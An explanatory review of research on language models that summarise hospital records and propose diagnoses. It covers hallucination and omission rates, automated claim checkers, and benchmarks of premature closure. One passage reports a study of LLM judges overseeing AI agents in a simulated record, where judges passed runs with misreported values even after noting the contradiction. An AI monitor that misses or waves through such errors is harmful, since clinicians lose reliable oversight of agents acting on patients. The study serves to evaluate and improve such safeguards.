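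Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* that GPT-4 and clinicians were about equally accurate at summarising simulated records. Seven primary care doctors in England wrote 70 records, each describing ten contacts with a practice. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each wrote a summary of about 100 words for each record. Three other doctors from the group then rated both summaries. They found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

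GPT-4 was less likely to leave out important information but more likely to include unnecessary information. Raters agreed that a summary had no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings for doctors' summaries, but only 40.5% for GPT-4's. Overall, they scored the doctors' summaries slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. They were not supposed to know who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly 89.8% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores. Ten entries in a tidy fictional record are also far easier to summarise than several years of real notes.

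These GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. Hospitals have since tried systems that revise their own drafts. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which software running on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each hospital-stay summary, checked and revised it against the notes in date order, and added citations. Stanford University (2026) reports that the 11 physicians on the unit used the drafts, though they were free to ignore them. This is encouraging, but doctors may use a summary without noticing its errors.

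### A low rate with a large denominator

The lowest published error rates come from a study of a different task, writing notes from transcripts of primary care consultations without using health records. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with 18 variations of the prompt and workflow on the same 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

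They found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. They also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%. Readers use whole notes, so the number of errors per note is more informative. An average note had 0.42 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. The omission rate is low partly because it is a share of every sentence in the consultation, presumably including greetings.

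Asgari's team cites an earlier study in which clinicians' notes averaged one error and four omissions. By comparison, GPT-4 had about as many omissions and somewhat fewer false statements, although the two studies may have used different counting methods.

### Why the tools cannot be ranked

Expressing each result as errors per summary makes the differences easier to see. The table leaves out omissions because neither automated detector counted them.

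| Summaries | Who checked them | Unsupported claims per AI summary | Unsupported claims per clinician's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inpatient tool, 2026 audit | Automated detector | 7.1 | Not measured |
| ChatEHR, late 2025 | Automated detector | 2.33 | Not measured |
| UCSF hospital stays, GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| UCSF emergency visits, GPT-4 | Physicians | 0.58 | Not measured |
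| Consultation transcripts, GPT-4 | Physicians | 0.42 | About 1, in an earlier study |
| Simulated primary care records, GPT-4 | Physicians | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The table shows higher error rates for newer models, more likely because the source texts differed than because summaries got worse. The older studies used short, simple texts, while the tools in hospitals work on long, messy records. The two highest figures also come from automated detectors, which probably flag somewhat too much, while physicians checking by hand probably overlook some errors.

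A tool can make fewer errors per summary just by writing less. ChatEHR had 2.33 unsupported claims per summary and Epic's tool had about seven, but that doesn't establish that ChatEHR is three times as reliable, because Shah and colleagues counted only the errors, not the claims. If an average ChatEHR summary had 20 claims, its error rate would be 11.7%, almost the same as the rate in the audit.

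The two detectors also count errors differently. The audit's detector examines individual claims, while Stanford's examines a 500-character passage and describes any problems in a sentence or two, so it could easily count three errors close together as one or two. Neither team tested the other's detector on its own summaries.

The prompts differ as well. ChatEHR users write their own requests, which can be narrow. One was for a summary of everything in the chart related to back pain, and another was for an account of an intensive care stay in 1,150 characters. Instructions can greatly affect the number of errors. In Asgari's experiments with the same model and the same 25 transcripts, one prompt produced one hallucination serious enough to affect care, while a workflow that first extracted a list of facts produced 25 such hallucinations.

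Finally, the patients were different. The audit covered inpatients in one health system, while Stanford's clinicians used ChatEHR for many purposes, including preparing for clinic visits and reading scans. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, used Asgari's evaluation method but cautions against comparing its results directly with the 1.47%, because the language, document type, input and AI system all differed. A fair comparison of the two American tools would require running both on the same patients' records and having the same physicians check the results.

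### How reviewers grade severity

An invented follow-up appointment and an invented stroke each count as one hallucination. To distinguish errors by their potential harm, both UCSF studies used a scale adapted from one by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It runs from 0 (no harm) to 7 (death). A 1 means distress or inconvenience, 2 means the patient might need additional treatment, 3 means temporary injury and 4 means permanent harm.

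Most errors scored very low. The average was 0.57 in the emergency study, where one senior physician did the scoring. In the discharge study, it was 1.35 for the model's errors and 1.34 for the physicians'. Many statements in a summary have little effect on what the next doctor does. For example, if GPT-4 adds that the patient should come back if symptoms get worse, which the original doctor never wrote, the advice is unsupported but probably sensible.

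However, an average score can obscure rare, serious errors. For example, nine harmless errors and one potentially fatal one average 0.7. Counting the errors at the top of the scale is more useful. In the discharge study, six of the model's roughly 290 errors scored 4 or more, as did five of the physicians' roughly 180. Ten of these eleven were omissions. The model's individual errors were therefore no more dangerous than the physicians', but there were more of them. This may be why reviewers gave its summaries a higher overall score for potential harm (0.84 against 0.36), though both scores are below the level of inconvenience.

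Asgari and colleagues used a simpler test, counting an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major. The team concludes that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that worked only on reducing hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors in place.

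The emergency study found the opposite order of severity. Hallucinations had the lowest average score, 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Much of this difference is probably because many of the hallucinations were routine follow-up advice.

At Stanford, a language model grades each summary from 1 (no harm) to 5 (death), based on the worst harm that could follow if someone used the summary without editing it. Shah and colleagues describe this scale but report no results from it, so the 2.33 unsupported claims per summary could be mostly trivial or include some dangerous ones. All of these scales measure potential harm, and none of the studies followed patients to find out whether an error in a summary had hurt anyone.

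### Errors that would change a diagnosis

The most serious error in the emergency study was a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the real diagnosis was migraine. The physician scored the error 6 out of 7. Privacy software had removed the part of the note that contained the diagnosis, and GPT-4 supplied its own. In a hospital, the note would normally include the diagnosis. But real records have gaps too, such as an unreadable scan or a missing letter, and a model could fill those in the same way.

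Reversing a test result can be just as misleading. In Williams and colleagues' study, one summary described a patient's HINTS exam, a bedside check of eye movements that helps doctors tell whether sudden dizziness comes from a stroke or the inner ear, as positive when it was negative. A false positive would probably lead to an unnecessary scan, while a false negative could lead doctors to send a patient with a stroke home. Another summary described a pelvic CT scan as normal when it was not.

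Asgari and colleagues found that negations, which contradict what someone said in the consultation, made up 30% of the hallucinations in their study. They consider negations the most worrying kind of hallucination. A reader who wasn't at the consultation has little chance of working out which version is true.

Summaries can omit the finding that points to a disease. Two omissions in the emergency study scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke. Another left out a patient's eye pressure, which doctors need to diagnose acute glaucoma, a condition that can cause blindness within days. Other summaries left out a heart murmur, a patient's sleepiness and unsteady walk, or a concern about a Tylenol overdose. The next doctor might still notice the murmur, but would have to ask the right question to learn about the overdose.

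A summary can also give the wrong reason for a correct fact. In one of the simulated cases, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose well, and the blood test that would show whether the disease was under control had not yet been done. Shemtob and colleagues report that this was the only error in GPT-4's summaries that a rater called a hallucination. A doctor who believed the summary might look for a cause of the supposed deterioration or add a second drug.

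Changes in certainty are easier to miss. Stanford's checking instructions count changing a "probable" diagnosis to "definite" in the summary as an inaccuracy. The name of the disease is still correct, so a quick comparison with the record might not reveal the change. But a doctor who reads that a diagnosis is definite has less reason to consider alternatives, and may cancel a test that could have ruled that diagnosis out.

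## Checking a summary against the record

An average summary from Epic's inpatient tool contains about 60 claims. Checking them all at five seconds each would take five minutes, which is about as long as a US physician spends on chart review per patient. Researchers have therefore built software to do the checking, usually with a second language model, known as an LLM judge, grading the summary. This software is fairly good at finding claims that shouldn't be in a summary but much worse at noticing when needed information is missing.

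### How a claim checker works

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical checker they built at Stanford from freely available models. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, first splits the summary and every note in the patient's record into claims. The software stores the claims from the notes in a database with their dates and the type of author.

For each claim, the software searches the database by wording and by meaning, reranks the results and gives the model up to 50 of the best matches. The model, now acting as the judge, labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason. "Not Supported" covers claims that are inaccurate or only partly right, while "Not Addressed" means that the retrieved statements don't mention the matter.

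According to one AI summary, for example, doctors put a breathing tube into a 77-year-old man because his septic shock was getting worse. The search found nursing notes recording that the tube was for a procedure, so the judge labeled the claim "Not Supported".

The splitting step can introduce its own errors. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, although that test cannot detect one.

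Models also differ in how finely they split text into facts. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) gave 2,168 clinical notes to four models and found that some produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Using a different model to split the same summaries could therefore change an error rate per claim, such as the 11.79% for Epic's tool.

### What 92.7% agreement means

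To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labeled each statement and the majority decided the final label. Other physicians settled the remaining disagreements. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the best agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

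However, the 92.7% is for whole sentences and the 88.5% is for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact reached 88.8%, practically the same as the clinicians. On whole sentences, the clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time, so VeriFact's lead looks larger there. But the comparison favors VeriFact, because its labels were compared with a consensus from which most individual mistakes had been removed, whereas each clinician was compared with other individual clinicians, who also make mistakes.

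The clinicians also disagreed most about the most important claims, those that might be unsupported. When at least one of them chose "Not Supported" for a statement in an AI summary, they agreed only about a third of the time. That figure is low partly because it excludes the easy statements that everyone considered supported. Still, it means physicians often differ about what counts as an unsupported claim, and the results of testing a checker are only as reliable as the labels used.

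VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, with 79.2% agreement on individual claims even when the two negative labels were counted as one. The doctors had included facts from conversations and from notes outside the dataset, which the software could not confirm. For the same reason, it may flag a correction that a doctor makes to an AI draft from memory.

### Why omissions are harder to find

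Like the detectors used on Epic's tool and ChatEHR, VeriFact can't find omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that asking an LLM judge whether anything important is missing barely works. They studied notes written from consultation transcripts, which are much shorter than health records. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower. A judge that guessed would do so 50% of the time.

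Eight versions of the judge, all running on the same GPT model, scored 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered statement and 50% to 63% when it was an omission. In real use, a judge has no correct copy of the note to compare it with. Two versions told to check for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because an omission leaves the judge no text to look up. They reverse the check, so that the software lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and only 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single request, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both are improvements, but they still missed most of the notes with omissions.

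The method is harder to apply to a health record. Nearly everything a patient tells a doctor in a short consultation may belong in the note, but most of a hospital record doesn't belong in a summary. A checker that reported every missing sentence would return most of the record, so it must first identify the important sentences.

### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries that doctors wrote before language models were common. Each summary shows which facts from a hospital stay a doctor thought worth including. The notes from 5,000 internal medicine stays at one academic medical center contained 2.9 million sentences, and GPT-5-mini compared each one with the doctor's summary of the same stay. The summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%.

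A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences fall into those two groups. It uses the wording, the surrounding sentences and details such as the type of note, the timing and how often the sentence recurs. For a new patient, OmitEHR scores every sentence in the notes, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, and asks an LLM judge whether the AI summary covers each of them. It displays the ones that the summary doesn't cover:

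possible omissions = (the K most important sentences) ∩ (sentences the summary does not cover)

Lin and colleagues set K to 100, so OmitEHR never checks a sentence ranked below 100th. Suppose the notes of the invented 68-year-old man include the radiologist's advice to repeat his lung scan. If that sentence ranks 40th, the judge checks the summary for the lump, doesn't find it, and OmitEHR shows the sentence to the doctor.

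The limit keeps the cost down because the language model reads at most 100 sentences, however long the record is. Checking one summary cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the judge or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and took 18 to 20 seconds. The team's comparison pipeline, in which a language model also rated the importance of every sentence, cost about six times as much and took about 1.6 times as long.

OmitEHR also gave better results when two clinicians reviewed 25 hospital stays that Gemini 2.5 Pro had summarized. They judged the ten highest-ranked suggestions from each method without knowing which method had produced them.

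| Mean per summary, out of ten suggestions | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The two clinicians often disagreed about which of OmitEHR's suggestions were worth reading, so the estimated share ranges from 28% to 56%. The true share could be lower, because each suggestion came with a short AI-written explanation of its context that may have swayed them, and the team included no decoys to test whether they were agreeing too readily.

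The review did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each stay. In a separate test, the 100 top-ranked sentences included on average only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini had labeled as reflected in the doctor's summary. Because the model learns from past summaries, it could also copy doctors' habits. If doctors often left small lung lumps out of their summaries, the model would learn to rank sentences about them low.

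### MED-OMIT and CARE

An earlier method, MED-OMIT, rates omissions by their effect on diagnosis. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) introduced it for notes of conversations between doctors and patients. The software lists the facts in the conversation, finds those missing from the AI note, and weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated differential diagnosis. The man's lump would get a heavy weight, because lung cancer looks much less likely without it. Leaving out a penicillin allergy could be fatal, but the allergy might get almost no weight because it rarely helps explain a patient's symptoms.

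Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed CARE at Stanford to look for both omissions and unsupported claims in summaries. GPT-5-mini rates every sentence in the source five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. CARE displays a sentence if its average ratings pass the thresholds for both importance and lack of coverage.

What distinguishes CARE is how it sets the thresholds. The team runs it on a set of documents in which GPT-5 has already labeled the errors. They then choose thresholds that should leave no more than 15% of omissions undisplayed in an average document, with 95% confidence. For unsupported claims, the aim is that no more than 15% of summaries contain one without a flag. If m of the n labeled summaries contain an unflagged error, the threshold must satisfy

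(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 100 labeled summaries, m can be at most 14. Adding 1 counts the next summary as if it will contain an unflagged error, which makes the threshold slightly stricter. The guarantee holds on average across similar documents, not for a particular patient, and is only as reliable as GPT-5's labels.

Checking a summary against the record works well for finding unsupported claims. CARE flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences, depending on the type of document. In 46 documents that clinicians had checked, it flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated.

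To reach its target for omissions in long documents, CARE had to display 62% to 72% of the source sentences. In one set of hospital records, that meant 236 sentences out of an average of 359, so a doctor might as well read the notes. Even then, 56% to 94% of the long documents had at least one omission that CARE did not display.

Three clinicians also tried CARE in 75 reviews. Without it, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, the clinicians found or the software displayed 79.0%, including displayed sentences that the clinicians ignored. The share the clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviews took about 11 minutes with or without CARE.

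CARE is therefore the better choice for a hospital that wants a stated limit on undetected omissions and accepts a lot of reading. OmitEHR gives the doctor a short list but no estimate of what is missing from it.

### Source links and the MedAgentBrief pilot

A simpler safeguard is to link each claim to the note it came from. MedAgentBrief, the software in Stanford's ten-week pilot, adds these links as it writes. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe three stages:

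1. **Draft.** The model writes a first version from the admission history and the latest progress note.
2. **Refine.** It works through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds important information and tags each new statement with the note it came from.
3. **Check.** It looks for unsupported claims and corrects them, and the software turns the tags into links.

In a test on 30 patients, physicians chose three facts per patient that a good summary must contain. GPT-4o included 48% of these facts when it wrote the summary in one step and 65% when it used the three stages, at a higher cost.

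The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran from August 1 to October 11, 2025. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, MedAgentBrief produced 1,274 overnight drafts covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of them. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that 25% had omissions, 20% had factual mistakes and 2% had invented content. The physicians reported no errors in the links.

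They rated 88 of the 100 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes that case. The summary included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drugs were to prevent an infection related to another condition. Independent reviewers decided that the summary posed no risk.

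Some omissions concerned events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A better check against the notes would not have found these omissions, because the notes didn't contain the missing facts. Other omissions were details that the model had not treated as important.

The study counted only the omissions that physicians identified, so it can't show how many they missed, although TechTarget quotes its conclusion that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". These physicians were also treating the patients, and a family doctor who reads the summary a week later would be less likely to notice a gap. Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief after the pilot and turned it off in April 2026, before its record-software vendor introduced a similar tool.

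Even a correct link shows only where a claim came from, and it helps only if clinicians open it. In the case of the 77-year-old man, a link could lead to a nursing note confirming the breathing tube, and a doctor in a hurry might not notice that the note gives a different reason for it. A link to an old note also doesn't show whether a later note corrected it.

### How reliable LLM judges are

Grolleau and colleagues also tested judges on an easier task, in which a jury of ten language models voted on whether a summary contained each key fact physicians had chosen. The team compared the jury's votes with the majority view of seven physicians, using kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance. The jury scored 81%, against an average of 67% when each physician was compared with the other six. On summaries from a second model, the jury scored 75%, only 2 points ahead of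 a single physician. These results support asking judges about specific facts, as Fox and colleagues recommend, but a physician has to name the facts first.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) is less reassuring. The study tested judges on the work of AI agents in a simulated health record, where the tasks included looking up laboratory results and ordering drugs. Ghafouri took correct runs and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six freely available models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

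Ghafouri scored the judges by subtracting the share of correct runs they flagged from the share of faulty runs they flagged. With only the agent's final answer, the judges scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct runs. With the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it retrieved from the record, they scored 0.75. Most of the improvement came from the actions and the data. The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made judges worse at noticing misreported values.

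Misreported values, such as a laboratory result that doesn't match the record, were the hardest errors to catch. Only 35% were flagged by a majority of the judges, although the judges had the correct values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noted the contradiction but still called the run safe. This is also a concern for summaries, because confused numbers were a recurring error in ChatEHR's.

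Medical training did not make a judge more reliable. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Adding more judges helped only a little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Combining the judges' majority vote with a program that applies fixed rules raised detection from 87% to 97%. Hospitals could probably use similar rules to check doses and laboratory values in summaries.

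### Why many flags are false alarms

Even an accurate checker produces many false alarms when most claims are true. Take an invented summary with 60 claims, four of them false, and a checker that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| True claims | 2.8 | 53.2 | 56 |
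| All claims | 6.4 | 53.6 | 60 |

The doctor gets about 6.4 flags, of which 2.8 (44%) are false alarms. If the checker's misses are independent, there is a 34% chance that it misses at least one false claim.

This checker is right on 94.7% of the claims, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 93.3%, since 56 of the 60 claims are true. An agreement rate like VeriFact's 92.7% is therefore a poor measure of how many false claims a checker catches. A hospital choosing a checker should ask for the share of false claims it catches and the share of true claims it flags.

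As summaries improve, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If only one of the 60 claims is false, the same checker raises about 3.9 flags, and 77% of them are false alarms. With Ghafouri's best judge, 63% of warnings would be correct if 5% of runs contained an error, but only 25% would be correct if 1% did. In an evaluation of Scout, another AI tool, most of the automated flags were mistaken. Doctors who keep opening notes and finding that the summary was right may start to ignore the flags, including the correct ones.

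### When the record is wrong

All of these checks rely on the record being correct. Suppose a clerk entered another patient's diabetes in the 68-year-old man's record, and doctors have since copied it into a dozen notes. If a summary lists diabetes among his conditions, VeriFact would find a dozen supporting statements, and a source link would lead to a real note signed by a doctor. If the summary leaves diabetes out, OmitEHR may well report it as an omission. Chung and colleagues point out that correcting the error in a new note doesn't solve the problem, because the old notes remain and the search can still retrieve them.

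## Proposing diagnoses from an incomplete record

Even a correct record may lack the fact that would identify a patient's illness. When someone arrives at an emergency department, a triage nurse adds a few lines to the record, covering age, sex, main complaint and vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Doctors add findings from an examination, blood tests and scans over the next few hours. A model that proposes diagnoses at the start has only the nurse's lines and any older notes on the patient.

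In an experiment described in *MedClarify* (2026), models diagnosed test cases less accurately when researchers hid one type of information at a time, such as symptoms, examination findings or laboratory results.

Some information never reaches the record, such as the result of a test that nobody ordered. A text-only model can read radiologists' reports but can't use the scans. Doctors also notice things they rarely write down, such as how ill a patient looks. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, mentioned the hesitation in a patient's voice when Narang interviewed him for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026). He thinks models are good at interviewing patients and combining information a physician has gathered, but bad at the rest of the investigation.

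### Absent, not asked and not recorded

Suppose the invented 68-year-old man, who was prescribed the blood thinner apixaban, suddenly becomes short of breath because of a clot in his lung. He stopped taking apixaban ten days ago because it made him bruise, but it is still on his medication list.

If a nurse had asked about missed doses and written "none", that would be evidence against a clot. This man's record doesn't mention missed doses, either because nobody asked or because he told someone who didn't write it down. A model that assumes he missed none will treat a clot as unlikely, because apixaban prevents clots, and may leave it off its list of possible diagnoses. The doctor then reads about heart failure and pneumonia, and may not order the scan that would show the clot.

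The record doesn't show whether the patient still takes his tablets. The model can't determine whether nobody asked, nobody recorded the answer, or the software didn't load the note. Whatever the reason, it only has to keep the clot on the list of possible diagnoses and point out that this information is missing.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses the term "reasoning from silence" for recognizing that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked. It describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models did not become more cautious as the histories became sparser.

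*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error using medical scoring rules, because they make it possible to calculate whether a missing fact matters. One such rule, the CHADS₂ score, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common type of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

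Let S_min be the total if all the missing items are absent, S_max the total if they are all present, and T the threshold. The available facts settle the question if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and leave it open if S_min < T ≤ S_max. For example, a 70-year-old with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no earlier stroke has one point. If the record does not mention diabetes, the total could be one or two, so the risk category is unknown. If the same patient had had a stroke, the total would be at least three, and diabetes would make no difference.

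Watanabe's team tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and used only scoring rules that each model could explain correctly. With complete information, the models answered 93% to 100% of questions correctly. When a missing item left the answer undetermined, the share of correct answers ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's share to 57%. Of the 125 errors in the step-by-step answers, 102 occurred because the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item.

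The team also told the models to choose "Unable to determine" when uncertain. This helped most of them on questions that couldn't be answered from the available facts, but some also began choosing it for answerable questions. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 81% to 62%. The instruction seems to have made models abstain more often without making them much better at identifying which facts mattered.

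### A test on 76 emergency patients

Despite these weaknesses, a model can do well with very little information. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, on the records of 76 emergency patients at Rodman's hospital. Rodman was one of the senior authors.

The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gives more detail on the method. The team selected patients at random from a two-week period, but only from those whom the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They took text directly from each record at three stages:

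1. **Triage.** The nurse's note, main complaint, presumptive diagnosis and vital signs.
2. **Emergency physician's evaluation.** The physician's history, examination and reasoning, with laboratory results and imaging reports.
3. **Admission.** The admitting doctors' history, examination, assessment and plan.

At each stage, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two experienced internists received the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Software reduced every list to plain disease names so that the writing style would not reveal the author. Two other internists had already worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and they scored the lists from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

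| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 was only two patients ahead of the better physician. The blinding worked well, since one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the scorers initially gave the same score only 54% of the time, so deciding what counted as "very close" took a fair amount of judgement.

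The triage result is the most informative of the three. By the second stage, the text included the emergency physician's reasoning, and by the third it included the admitting doctors' assessment, so o1 and the two internists could pick up a diagnosis that someone else had already made. Even at triage, the text included a presumptive diagnosis.

Brodeur and colleagues note that they tested text only and that performance may differ in other places and among other patients. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide who needs treatment first and where each patient should go. Nobody used o1's lists to treat these patients, so the study can't show whether they would have improved care. The team calls for trials to test this.

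The comparison has other weaknesses. The two physicians were internists, and emergency doctors might have done better at triage. Because the hospital had admitted all 76 patients, the study provides little evidence about people who look well enough to go home but have a dangerous condition. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the study doesn't analyze the patients for whom o1 failed. The 25 such patients at triage could include a disproportionate number of older people or people who don't speak English.

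### Twenty-one models on teaching cases

Two weeks earlier, another study had seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*), Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.

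As each case unfolded, the models had to name the conditions that could explain the findings, then choose tests, give a final diagnosis and plan treatment. The original questions let readers select several options. The models gave free-text answers, which medical students matched to those options. An answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

By this standard, the models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. They failed least often on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early and that nobody should rely on them for unsupervised decisions.

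### Whether the two studies conflict

The contrast comes mainly from the scoring.

| | Brodeur and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 76 emergency patients | 29 teaching cases |
| Models | o1 and GPT-4o | 21, including o1 and GPT-4o |
| A list succeeds if | It contains the final diagnosis or one very close to it | It contains every correct option and no incorrect one |
| Physicians for comparison | Two | None |

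If the breathless man's list of five diagnoses includes a clot in the lung, it passes Brodeur's test even if the other four are poor. The same list fails Rao's test if it leaves out any other condition that the answer key requires.

Full credit is also hard to get when a question has many parts. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 82% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all eight right only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸), a failure rate of about 80%. Rao and colleagues also report an accuracy measure that appears to give partial credit. Accuracy on that measure was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis, a clear but much less dramatic gap.

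Both studies included o1 and GPT-4o, so the choice of models explains little of the difference in results. Rao's team turned off optional reasoning settings, which may have lowered some scores. The choice of cases probably matters more. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested models on 104 unusually difficult cases, presented in stages. The preview version of o1 named the correct main diagnosis in 40.2% of cases from the history and examination, and in 53.9% after basic tests. These figures are lower than those from Boston partly because only the main diagnosis counted.

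The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can include the right diagnosis more often than two physicians and still produce an incomplete list. Rao's study can't show whether physicians' lists would be more complete, because it included no physicians. A failed question also doesn't prove that the model settled on one answer too early, since naming one extra condition counts as a failure too.

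Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the weakness in differential diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. On average, the models scored 66.6% for the diagnosis but only 43.6% for weighing the alternatives, which was every model's weakest area. In another of Brodeur's experiments, the preview version of o1 did not name significantly more of the dangerous "cannot-miss" conditions at triage than physicians did. For a doctor who wants to know what else to rule out, these results are less reassuring than the 67.1%.

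### Answering too soon

Premature closure means committing to a diagnosis before there is enough information, which doctors also do. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models for it by removing the correct option from 250 medical exam questions. Although the models could decline to answer, they chose a wrong option 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time.

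Telling the models to hold back when uncertain reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. Most models lost little accuracy on normal questions, but Grok 3, which improved the most, also got more normal questions wrong.

The team then tested the models on questions from realistic health conversations. When a question lacked necessary context but contained no warning signs, the models gave an inappropriately definite answer 73% to 96% of the time, compared with 5% to 36% when the question suggested an emergency. They were much better at responding to danger signs than at detecting missing facts, which is a problem when the missing fact is a danger sign. Language models graded these answers, and *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that the choice of grader can change how safe a model appears.

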